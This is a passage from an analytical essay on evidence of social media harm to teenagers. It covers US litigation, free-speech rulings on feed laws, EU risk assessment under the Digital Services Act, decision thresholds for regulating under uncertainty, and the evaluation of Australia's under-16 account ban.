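The comparison works for dividing responsibility, but one of her inferences about the science does not hold. She reasoned that if studies find harm without looking at particular content, this "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral". Suppose half of teenagers see mostly dieting videos, which raise their symptoms by 1 point, and the other half see cooking videos, which have no effect. A study that ignores content would find an average increase of 0.5 points, even though all the harm comes from the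 dieting videos.

Researchers could separate the effects of design from those of content by showing two groups the same posts with different features, such as infinite scroll for one group and numbered pages for the other. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist testifying for the plaintiffs, could not name any such studies when the companies' lawyers asked about them. The feed-ranking trials don't separate the two effects, because changing the order of a feed also changes which posts people see. The distinction may not make sense for engagement ranking, because the design consists of selecting posts.

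### Experts and evidence in federal court

The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, distinguished design from content separately for each feature. The school districts are suing in her court for negligence and public nuisance, and an earlier ruling determined which alleged defects could support those claims. The table lists the main alleged defects.

| Could support the claims | Could not |
|---|---|
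| Weak age checks | Algorithms that promote addictive engagement |
| Ineffective parental controls and notifications | Feeds with no beginning or end |
| No option for users to limit their sessions | No default limits on session length |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Notifications timed to promote addiction |
| Unlabelled filters and edited images | Recommending minors' accounts to adult strangers |

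Engagement ranking is therefore protected in the federal school cases, although it is central to the public debate. The judge left open whether companies could be liable for failing to warn users about the risk of addiction from any feature. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the court admitted Goldfield's opinions on personalized algorithms and infinite scroll.

Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, was the first school district due for trial. In February 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss its case. At that stage, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiff, so the decision meant only that a reasonable jury could find for the district.

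The district's argument about age checks shows that jurors may infer causation without much direct evidence. Company documents indicated that many children under 13 used the platforms. In a 2021 survey, 19.2% of the district's sixth graders reported checking social media "every couple of minutes". A principal described the disruption that compulsive use caused among fifth and sixth graders. The judge held that jurors could infer from this evidence that effective age checks would have kept these children off the platforms and spared the school some of the disruption. Kentucky law allows such circumstantial evidence if it points to a probable cause, not just a possible one.

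This argument is about access, so experiments in which people leave a platform are more relevant to it than experiments that change how posts are ranked. But it is mainly about distraction at school, which few of the experiments measured.

The district claimed $62,330 for items such as phone storage and monitoring software, and $2,183 for property damage from a TikTok challenge. Most of its claim, between $2.2 million and $3.0 million, was for staff time. Its expert estimated lost teaching time by asking teachers how many minutes social media took from a typical day at various points since 2014. Such recollections are very uncertain, but under Kentucky law, uncertainty about the amount doesn't defeat a claim if the damage itself is reasonably certain.

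Federal judges assess experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not to be reliable. The companies argued that the plaintiffs' experts had ignored the judge's feature-by-feature rulings, according to MLex's *Social media companies argue for excluding experts in US social media suit* (2025). The judge still admitted much of their testimony on general causation. In February she refused to exclude six experts on disruption and costs to schools, according to Law360's *In re*, a running list of news about the case.

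She was stricter with some of the companies' experts, and in March 2026 she excluded three opinions by two of them. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) says this prevented the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. The companies could still cross-examine the plaintiffs' experts, but jurors who hear mainly from one side's scientists may think the field is more united than it is.

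Lawyers at Hollingsworth LLP, a firm that advises defendants, made the opposite complaint to the plaintiffs'. Their paper *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) argues that the court left the jury to settle questions of reliability that the amended rule requires a judge to decide. It contrasts the case with recent litigation over Sig Sauer pistols and the blood-pressure drug valsartan, in which judges excluded experts after checking how they had applied their methods.

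Their criticism is strongest when an expert uses studies of total social media use to support a claim about one feature, such as weak parental controls. Few studies isolate these features, and citing many other studies doesn't make up for that. The criticism is weaker if it implies that an expert can't combine imperfect studies, because researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer in much the same way.

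### The Los Angeles verdict

Lawyers in mass litigation often begin with a few bellwether trials, which help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Law360 reports that Snap and TikTok settled before the first one in Los Angeles, leaving only Meta and YouTube as defendants when jury selection began in January 2026. In March, the jury found both companies liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded a total of $6 million.

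In June, a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and will submit its arguments later (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). TikTok reached a settlement in principle with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case.

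The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one person's injury. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. The jurors saw evidence about the plaintiff's own life that no cohort study contains, so they may well have been right about her. But lawyers don't choose bellwether plaintiffs to represent the average teenager, so the finding may not apply to teenagers in general.

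Jurors also have to judge the companies' conduct. Evidence that a company stopped inconvenient research, as Meta did with Project Mercury, could help show negligence, but it is of little use in estimating the size of an effect. Appeals courts usually decide whether the trial judge applied the law correctly, so a successful appeal would not be evidence that the feeds are safe.

### The settlement with the states

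A group of 29 states brought a separate federal case against Meta, partly over matters other than mental illness. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion*, a pretrial ruling in the case, covers claims that Meta deceived the public and violated COPPA, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. A state could win on either claim without proving that Instagram had made anyone depressed.

In July 2026, Law360 reported that the judge had called both sides' estimates of the possible penalty "extreme". The states had proposed $1.4 trillion, which she considered unreasonable, and Meta had proposed $4 million, which she said was "not even a slap on the hand". The case was due to go before her and an advisory jury of eight in August. That month, Meta settled with the states for about $17 billion.

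We can infer little about causation from the size of the settlement, because even a small chance of an enormous penalty can justify a large payment. If Meta had thought it had a 5% chance of losing $340 billion, its expected loss would have been 0.05 × $340 billion = $17 billion. It could then have settled for that amount while believing it would probably win. Legal fees, bad publicity and executives' time in court would also have been reasons to settle. The payment does show that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but that included the risk of losing on the deception and privacy claims.

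### Free speech and laws on addictive feeds

A state that restricts feeds by law may have to meet a higher standard of evidence than someone suing for damages, because the First Amendment protects speech from government restrictions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the leading precedent on media harm to children, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors.

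Because the law targeted games for their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to draft it narrowly. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies. The majority rejected this argument because the state bore the risk of uncertainty and nearly all the research was based on correlation. The effects were also small, and the state's leading researcher had found similar effects from watching cartoons, which California did not restrict.

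Most cohort studies of social media would be weak evidence under this test. The deactivation trials and the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges would be stronger, but a state defending a limit on ranking would need evidence about how ranking affects minors.

Courts may apply intermediate rather than strict scrutiny to a law that regulates how a feed works regardless of its subject matter. The law must then serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny also gives legislators more room to act on reasonable predictions. Restricting a ranking system may raise a weaker free-speech objection if the system isn't the platform's own expression.

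In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them as protected expression when the platform applies its own content standards. It did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Engagement-ranked feeds come close to this description, though most platforms also demote some posts under their own rules.

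Lower courts have reached different results in preliminary rulings on state laws:

- Utah banned autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications on minors' accounts. In September 2024, a federal judge blocked the law under strict scrutiny, finding that the state had not shown a clear causal relationship between minors' social media use and poor mental health.
- California barred platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using data about the user, without a parent's consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left this rule in place, because the industry group challenging it had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. The court blocked a separate rule on hiding like counts.
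- Florida barred children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and required parental consent at 14 and 15. In November 2025, another appeals court allowed the state to enforce the law during the appeal, reasoning that it would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

Utah lost under a test that demanded proof of causation, while Florida benefited from one that allows more uncertainty. The science did not change enough between these rulings to explain the different outcomes. In California, the main dispute about feeds was whether they were speech. Lawmakers can therefore improve a law's chances in court by regulating design without reference to subject matter, even if no new studies appear. None of these rulings establishes that the restrictions will improve mental health.

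### Risk assessment in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on minors and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find.

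A regulator can therefore act without identifying an injured teenager or proving that a feature caused her depression. It can find a violation if a company failed to study a foreseeable risk properly, or studied it and then did too little about it. The law also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user, whether or not anyone has shown that profiling is harmful.

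In February 2026, the European Commission used this standard against TikTok in preliminary findings. It identified infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations as addictive features. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested changes to the basic design, including effective breaks and a different recommendation system.

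TikTok rejected the Commission's findings and had a right to respond before any final decision. A final decision against a platform can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission cited research on compulsive behavior, but its case does not depend on estimating how much TikTok's ranking worsens depression. A company can't defend itself just by pointing out that the evidence of injury is inconclusive, because the law requires the company to investigate that uncertainty.

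## How much evidence should be enough to regulate

Bradford Hill ended his 1965 lecture by asking when evidence of harm is strong enough to act on. He thought scientists should judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, but anyone deciding whether to act should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. He might restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because neither the patient nor the drug industry would suffer much if the suspicion proved wrong. Fair evidence might be enough to justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in one workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel at home that they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

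Austin Bradford Hill said that even very strong evidence need not amount to certainty. All scientific work is incomplete, he said, but that does not free anyone to ignore existing knowledge or postpone the action it seems to demand.

### A threshold for acting

He gave no numbers, but a simple calculation captures his argument. Let p be the probability that the feeds cause harm, H the size of the harm if it is real, and e the share of it that a rule would avert. C is the cost of the rule, including whatever users lose, in the same units as H. The rule is worth having if the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost:

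p × H × e > C, or p > C / (H × e)

Suppose the rule costs 6 units (C), the feeds do 100 units of harm if they are harmful (H), and the rule averts 30% of that harm (e). The threshold is then 6 / 30 = 20%, so a government that sees a 25% chance of harm should act, even though it thinks the feeds are probably harmless. Doubling the cost raises the threshold to 40%. If the cost stays at 6 but teenagers evade the rule so easily that it averts only 5% of the harm, the threshold is 6 / 5 = 120%, and even certainty that the feeds are harmful would not justify the rule.

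People will disagree about these values, especially about what a teenager loses when she can't reach her friends online. The formula doesn't resolve these disagreements, so people who agree on the science can still reasonably disagree about a law. The share averted can also be negative, as in the trial where hiding toxic posts seems to have raised users' symptoms.

### What waiting is worth

The threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait for better data. Suppose the figures above cover ten years and the chance of harm is 30%. Acting now gains 24 units if the harm is real (30 − 6) and loses 6 if it isn't, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 24 − 0.7 × 6 = 3 units. If a two-year trial would settle the question, the government could wait and act only if the trial found harm. It would miss two of the ten years but avoid imposing a useless rule, and its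 expected gain would be 0.3 × 0.8 × 24, or about 5.8 units. With these numbers, acting now is better than waiting only if the chance of harm is above about 56%.

This is a good argument for waiting, but only if the trial takes place. The threshold would fall to 43% if the trial had only an even chance of giving an answer, and would return to 20% if nobody ran it. The companies are best placed to run such trials, but Meta halted Project Mercury after its pilot. A government that waits for evidence should therefore require someone to produce it.

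### Small averages and clinical cases

Small average effects like those in the better studies can add many clinical cases across a large population, so they may justify more regulation than their size suggests. Facebook's arrival at US colleges, for example, worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of a population score above a clinical cutoff, which puts the cutoff 1.282 SD above the average. If everyone's symptoms rise by 0.085 SD, the cutoff is only 1.197 SD above the new average, and 11.6% of people score above it. In a population of a million, that is about 16,000 extra cases.

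The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. The same average shift could come from a random tenth of people getting worse by 0.85 SD, which would put 12.3% above the cutoff. It could also come from the half with the fewest symptoms getting worse by 0.17 SD, in which case none of them would reach the cutoff and the share would stay at 10%. In the college study, the researchers estimated that depression rose by about 2 percentage points from 25%, while a uniform shift of 0.085 SD would have raised it by nearly 3.

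The extra cases may not last, either. The calculation gives only the share of people above the cutoff at one time, and 16,000 people who feel depressed for a month suffer much less than they would if it lasted years.

Also, a rule may not fully reverse the shift. In the trial on X, people who switched to the ranked feed began following different accounts, so a later ban on ranking might leave part of its influence in place. If a rule undid 30% of the shift, the share above the cutoff would fall from 11.6% to 11.1%, preventing about 5,000 cases per million people. A government should compare the rule's cost with those 5,000 cases, not with the 16,000 the feeds may have caused.

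### Who should have to prove what

Halsall, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Applying the commercial determinants of health framework*, argue for precaution because they think waiting for researchers to settle the causal debate prolongs serious harm to young people. They want to make platforms responsible for safety, through standards and outside oversight, instead of children and their families. Their argument is strongest for harms whose cause is hardly in dispute, such as sexual exploitation by strangers, and weaker for effects on brain development or depression, where much of the evidence they cite is correlational. Precaution also doesn't determine which rule a government should choose, because rules carry risks too. A ban on accounts, for example, might cut an isolated teenager off from the only people she talks to.

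The US Supreme Court took nearly the opposite position in *Brown*, the video game case, and made the state bear the risk of uncertainty. Requiring proof before restriction protects people from losing something they value because of a mistaken theory. But the companies control the feeds and most of the data, so a state may fail to prove harm only because nobody outside the companies could run the right study.

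Medicines regulators require manufacturers to show in trials that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* proposes a milder rule, under which platforms would have to demonstrate how they reduce the risks that recommendations pose to children, and test with children whether controls such as a "Not interested" button work. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some of this. The Bristol proposals draw on interviews with 27 people aged 14 to 19, who showed the researchers their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Some said that posts which had comforted them at first became upsetting through repetition, and that their feeds drifted back to distressing topics after they had tried to change them. Interviews like these can show how a feed might cause harm but can't measure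 how often it does.

A company could show that any harm from its feed is probably below a set limit, but it could not prove that the feed is harmless. If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out harm above 0.05 SD. A trial that size would be very large for a university but small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, which is the best argument for making companies do the testing. The comparison with medicines is imperfect, though, because a drug stays the same after approval, while X changed its ranking weights several times in 2026. A regulator would therefore have to decide which changes need a new trial. Applying the medicines model strictly would also mean taking existing feeds off the market until the companies had tested them.

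The researchers at Born in Bradford, who are planning the IRL trial in schools, think the debate about causation distracts from testing what might help. Teenagers in their study reported spending an average of three and a half hours a day on social media. The researchers estimate that this is about 1,200 hours a year, as much as a pupil with perfect attendance spends at school. They doubt anyone would try to estimate the average effect of school on mental health, yet they say everyone accepts that schools are a good place to improve it. They add that parents and teenagers already agree they spend too much time on their phones.

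But a trial of an intervention still tests causation. The Bradford trial will estimate how a one-hour limit affects pupils' anxiety, which is a different causal question from how social media has affected them so far, and a more useful one for a government choosing a rule. Bradford Hill made a similar point at the start of his lecture, when he said that the decisive question in preventive medicine is whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurs.

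### From data access to age bans

The mildest measure is requiring platforms to share data with researchers. Data sharing averts no harm by itself, so the threshold formula doesn't apply to it. Its value comes from improving later decisions. In the ten-year example, a definite answer raised the expected gain from 3 units to 5.8, so getting that answer is worth up to 2.8 units to a government. Surveys and cohort studies are enough to justify the requirement, because they establish that harm is possible but leave its size uncertain. The law should cover the results of companies' own experiments as well as records of what people watched, because without random assignment, even perfect records of use would leave the problem of self-selection.

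The other measures restrict what platforms can offer to minors. In the table, H is 100 throughout, and the costs and shares averted are invented.

| Measure for minors | C | e | Threshold | Study that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer default settings | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10% | Trial that changes the default at random |
| Option of a chronological feed | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15% | Trial that offers the option at random |
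| Ban on engagement ranking | 5 | 0.20 | 25% | Long feed trial with minors, including new accounts |
| Ban on accounts | 20 | 0.40 | 50% | Trial or staged introduction in whole schools or regions |

Autoplay and night-time notifications could be off by default, with users free to turn them back on. A mistaken default would do little harm, and a company could reverse it in a day. Platforms could also test each default on a random sample of accounts within weeks. Silencing notifications at night would be a sensible first step, since families in the British government's pilots found a curfew the easiest restriction to keep to.

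A chronological option also costs little to provide, but it helps only those who choose it. Before the trial on X, about a quarter of participants used the chronological feed. To avoid self-selection, a trial should compare everyone offered the option with everyone not offered it.

A ban on engagement ranking needs evidence about how ranking affects minors, which none of the feed trials provides. The most useful trial would assign new accounts to a feed from their first day, give classmates the same feed, and measure depression and anxiety over at least a school year. It would also have to measure any new harms from the replacement feed, such as the extra untrustworthy content in Facebook's chronological feed in 2020.

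A ban on accounts removes the benefits of a platform along with the harm, so it needs the strongest evidence. The deactivation trials are a poor guide to the effects of a ban because participants mostly quit while the people they knew stayed on. The college study is also a poor guide because Facebook has changed so much since then. A trial with whole schools, or a ban that began in some regions before others, would measure what happens when nearly everyone a teenager knows loses access too.

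### Australia's under-16 law

Australia had no study of that kind when it passed its Social Media Minimum Age Act in 2024. The law, which took effect on December 10, 2025, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered that it covered ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties, but companies risk fines of up to A$109.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people who aren't logged in.

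The case for Australia's social media minimum age law was largely precautionary. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, report that the government presented it as a way to reduce or delay exposure to online harm and support healthier development. A parliamentary committee had called social media a "wicked problem" because it connects and informs people but also uses opaque algorithms that may expose some users to harm. Barnes and colleagues describe the research on harm as largely correlational, with links that are often weak and differ between individuals.

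Australian data from just before the ban were no stronger. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians intended to continue using social media*, the psychologist José César Perales reviewed a survey of adolescents and described the association between having an account and anxiety or depression scores as very weak or negligible. Evidence of this kind can't meet a threshold much above 50%, but legislators who thought harm very likely for other reasons, or thought a ban would have few downsides, could still have judged the ban worthwhile. They also had to assume that the platforms would enforce it.

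### How Australia is evaluating the ban

The regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and 11 academic advisers. It recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, shortly before the ban began, according to its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). It plans to survey them until late 2027, with a final report in early 2028. The academics can publish their own analyses without eSafety's approval.

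The evaluation will lose much of its precision over time. eSafety expects about half the sample to drop out at each survey, leaving 450 to 560 pairs for the last one. If children's first and last symptom scores correlate at 0.5, a sample of 500 has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.13 SD, roughly twice the benefit of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. Phone records would measure use more reliably, but few families want to share them. Of 3,036 children the researchers could invite to have their phone use tracked, 318 installed the software and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026.

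The main problem is that the ban began everywhere on the same day. No Australian children of the same age remained outside it, so researchers can't observe how these children would have felt without it, and a larger sample would not change that. If symptoms rise by 0.10 SD over two years as children get older, and the ban lowers them by 0.06 SD, the surveys would show a rise of 0.04 SD, and the ban would look useless or even harmful.

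eSafety plans to compare children who comply with the restrictions and children who don't. This brings back self-selection, because a girl who gives up her accounts may have stricter parents, or may never have liked Instagram much. The regulator acknowledges that such comparisons can't rule out other explanations. It expects stronger evidence that the law contributed to a change than that the law caused it.

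### The first three months

eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (January 2026) reports that companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025. The results of surveys of children are less impressive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the ban and about three months after it began.

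| Survey answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thought most children of the same age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent was unaware that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Weak enforcement explains much of this. Among children who still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that by March the regulator had identified serious compliance failures at five major platforms. The fall in parents' awareness may be a harmful effect of the law, since a child who hides her use may also hide a problem she runs into online. But parents may just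 have been more attentive before the ban, when it was often in the news.

The survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, well-being or psychological distress, but this isn't evidence that social media is harmless, because the survey could not have detected a realistic benefit. The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.06 SD, the average improvement across all children would be 0.006 SD, and researchers would need about 200,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The survey does show that the law has so far averted little harm. If the share of harm averted is about the same as the relative fall in use, roughly 5%, a cost of only 5 units would raise the threshold to 100%.

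Comparing only before and after a ban can mislead. The children did homework more often after the ban began, but the first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. eSafety suggests that this may explain the increase.

Barnes and colleagues partly made up for the missing comparison group by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger ones. They used this design, called regression discontinuity, to look for a sudden jump in use at the age limit. They found no significant jump among 408 teenagers about three months after the ban began. However, they had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The comparison is also blurred because a teenager who turned 16 a month before the second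 survey had been covered by the ban for its first two months.

Their simpler results suggest the law may have had some effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The difference between these changes is 18 percentage points, but that estimate comes from small groups and assumes that younger and older teenagers would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers plan another survey for December 2026. Even with more participants, their main comparison would measure the law's effect on teenagers about to turn 16, who have many friends old enough to keep their accounts. The effect on a 12-year-old could be quite different.

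### Introducing a rule in stages

eSafety explains that a randomized trial of the ban was impossible because the law applied nationwide, but the single start date was itself a choice. Parliament could have introduced the ban in some places first, in random order, and used the rest of the country as a comparison group.

Australia has too few states and territories to test a rule by introducing it in some of them first. There are 70 ways to choose which 4 of the 8 go first. If the rule had no effect, there would still be a 2 in 70 chance, or about 3%, that all 4 early ones would do better than all 4 late ones, or all 4 would do worse. Any less clear difference could easily be chance. Dividing the country into a hundred or more school districts would give a far more precise answer. Each district would have to be large enough to include most of a teenager's friends, or the study would measure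 something closer to the effect of one teenager leaving a platform while their friends stay.

Staging also has a higher expected gain than either acting everywhere or waiting, at least in the ten-year example. With a 30% chance of harm, acting everywhere at once and learning nothing had an expected gain of 3 units, and waiting for a two-year trial had a gain of 5.8. If the rule instead starts in half the country and its effect is known for certain after two years, the government can then extend it to everyone or drop it. The first two years bring an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3 units, and the remaining eight bring 5.8, for a total of 6.1. This is much more than the gain from acting everywhere but only slightly more than the gain from waiting, and the advantage over waiting would disappear if starting the rule involved large unrecoverable costs, such as building age checks.

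Staging the ban treats children differently depending on where they live. Those in the late districts go without protection for two years if the ban works, and those in the early districts suffer if it does more harm than good. But when nobody knows which is true, a random order is fair in the sense that every district has the same chance of going first. The test would also depend on platforms enforcing the ban properly in the early districts, where teenagers could pretend to be somewhere else. If Australia had staged its ban with the same weak age checks, the results would mostly have measured the effect of the checks.

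Other countries are now unintentionally creating a rough version of a staged introduction. Barnes and colleagues report that the British government announced plans for an under-16 restriction in June 2026, and that France's National Assembly has passed a bill for under-15s. Researchers can compare countries that start early with those that start later, as they did with colleges that got Facebook at different times. However, there will be few countries to compare, and their age limits, enforcement and surveys will differ. Any of these countries could still introduce its own law in stages within its borders.

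According to a BMJ Group summary of one analysis, evaluations should also cover school engagement, friendships and the companies' responses, and this "need not delay action". Introducing a rule in stages fits that advice, because the evaluation begins with the rule. Staging would be even easier for a rule on ranking, because a platform could change the feed for whole districts without closing anyone's account.
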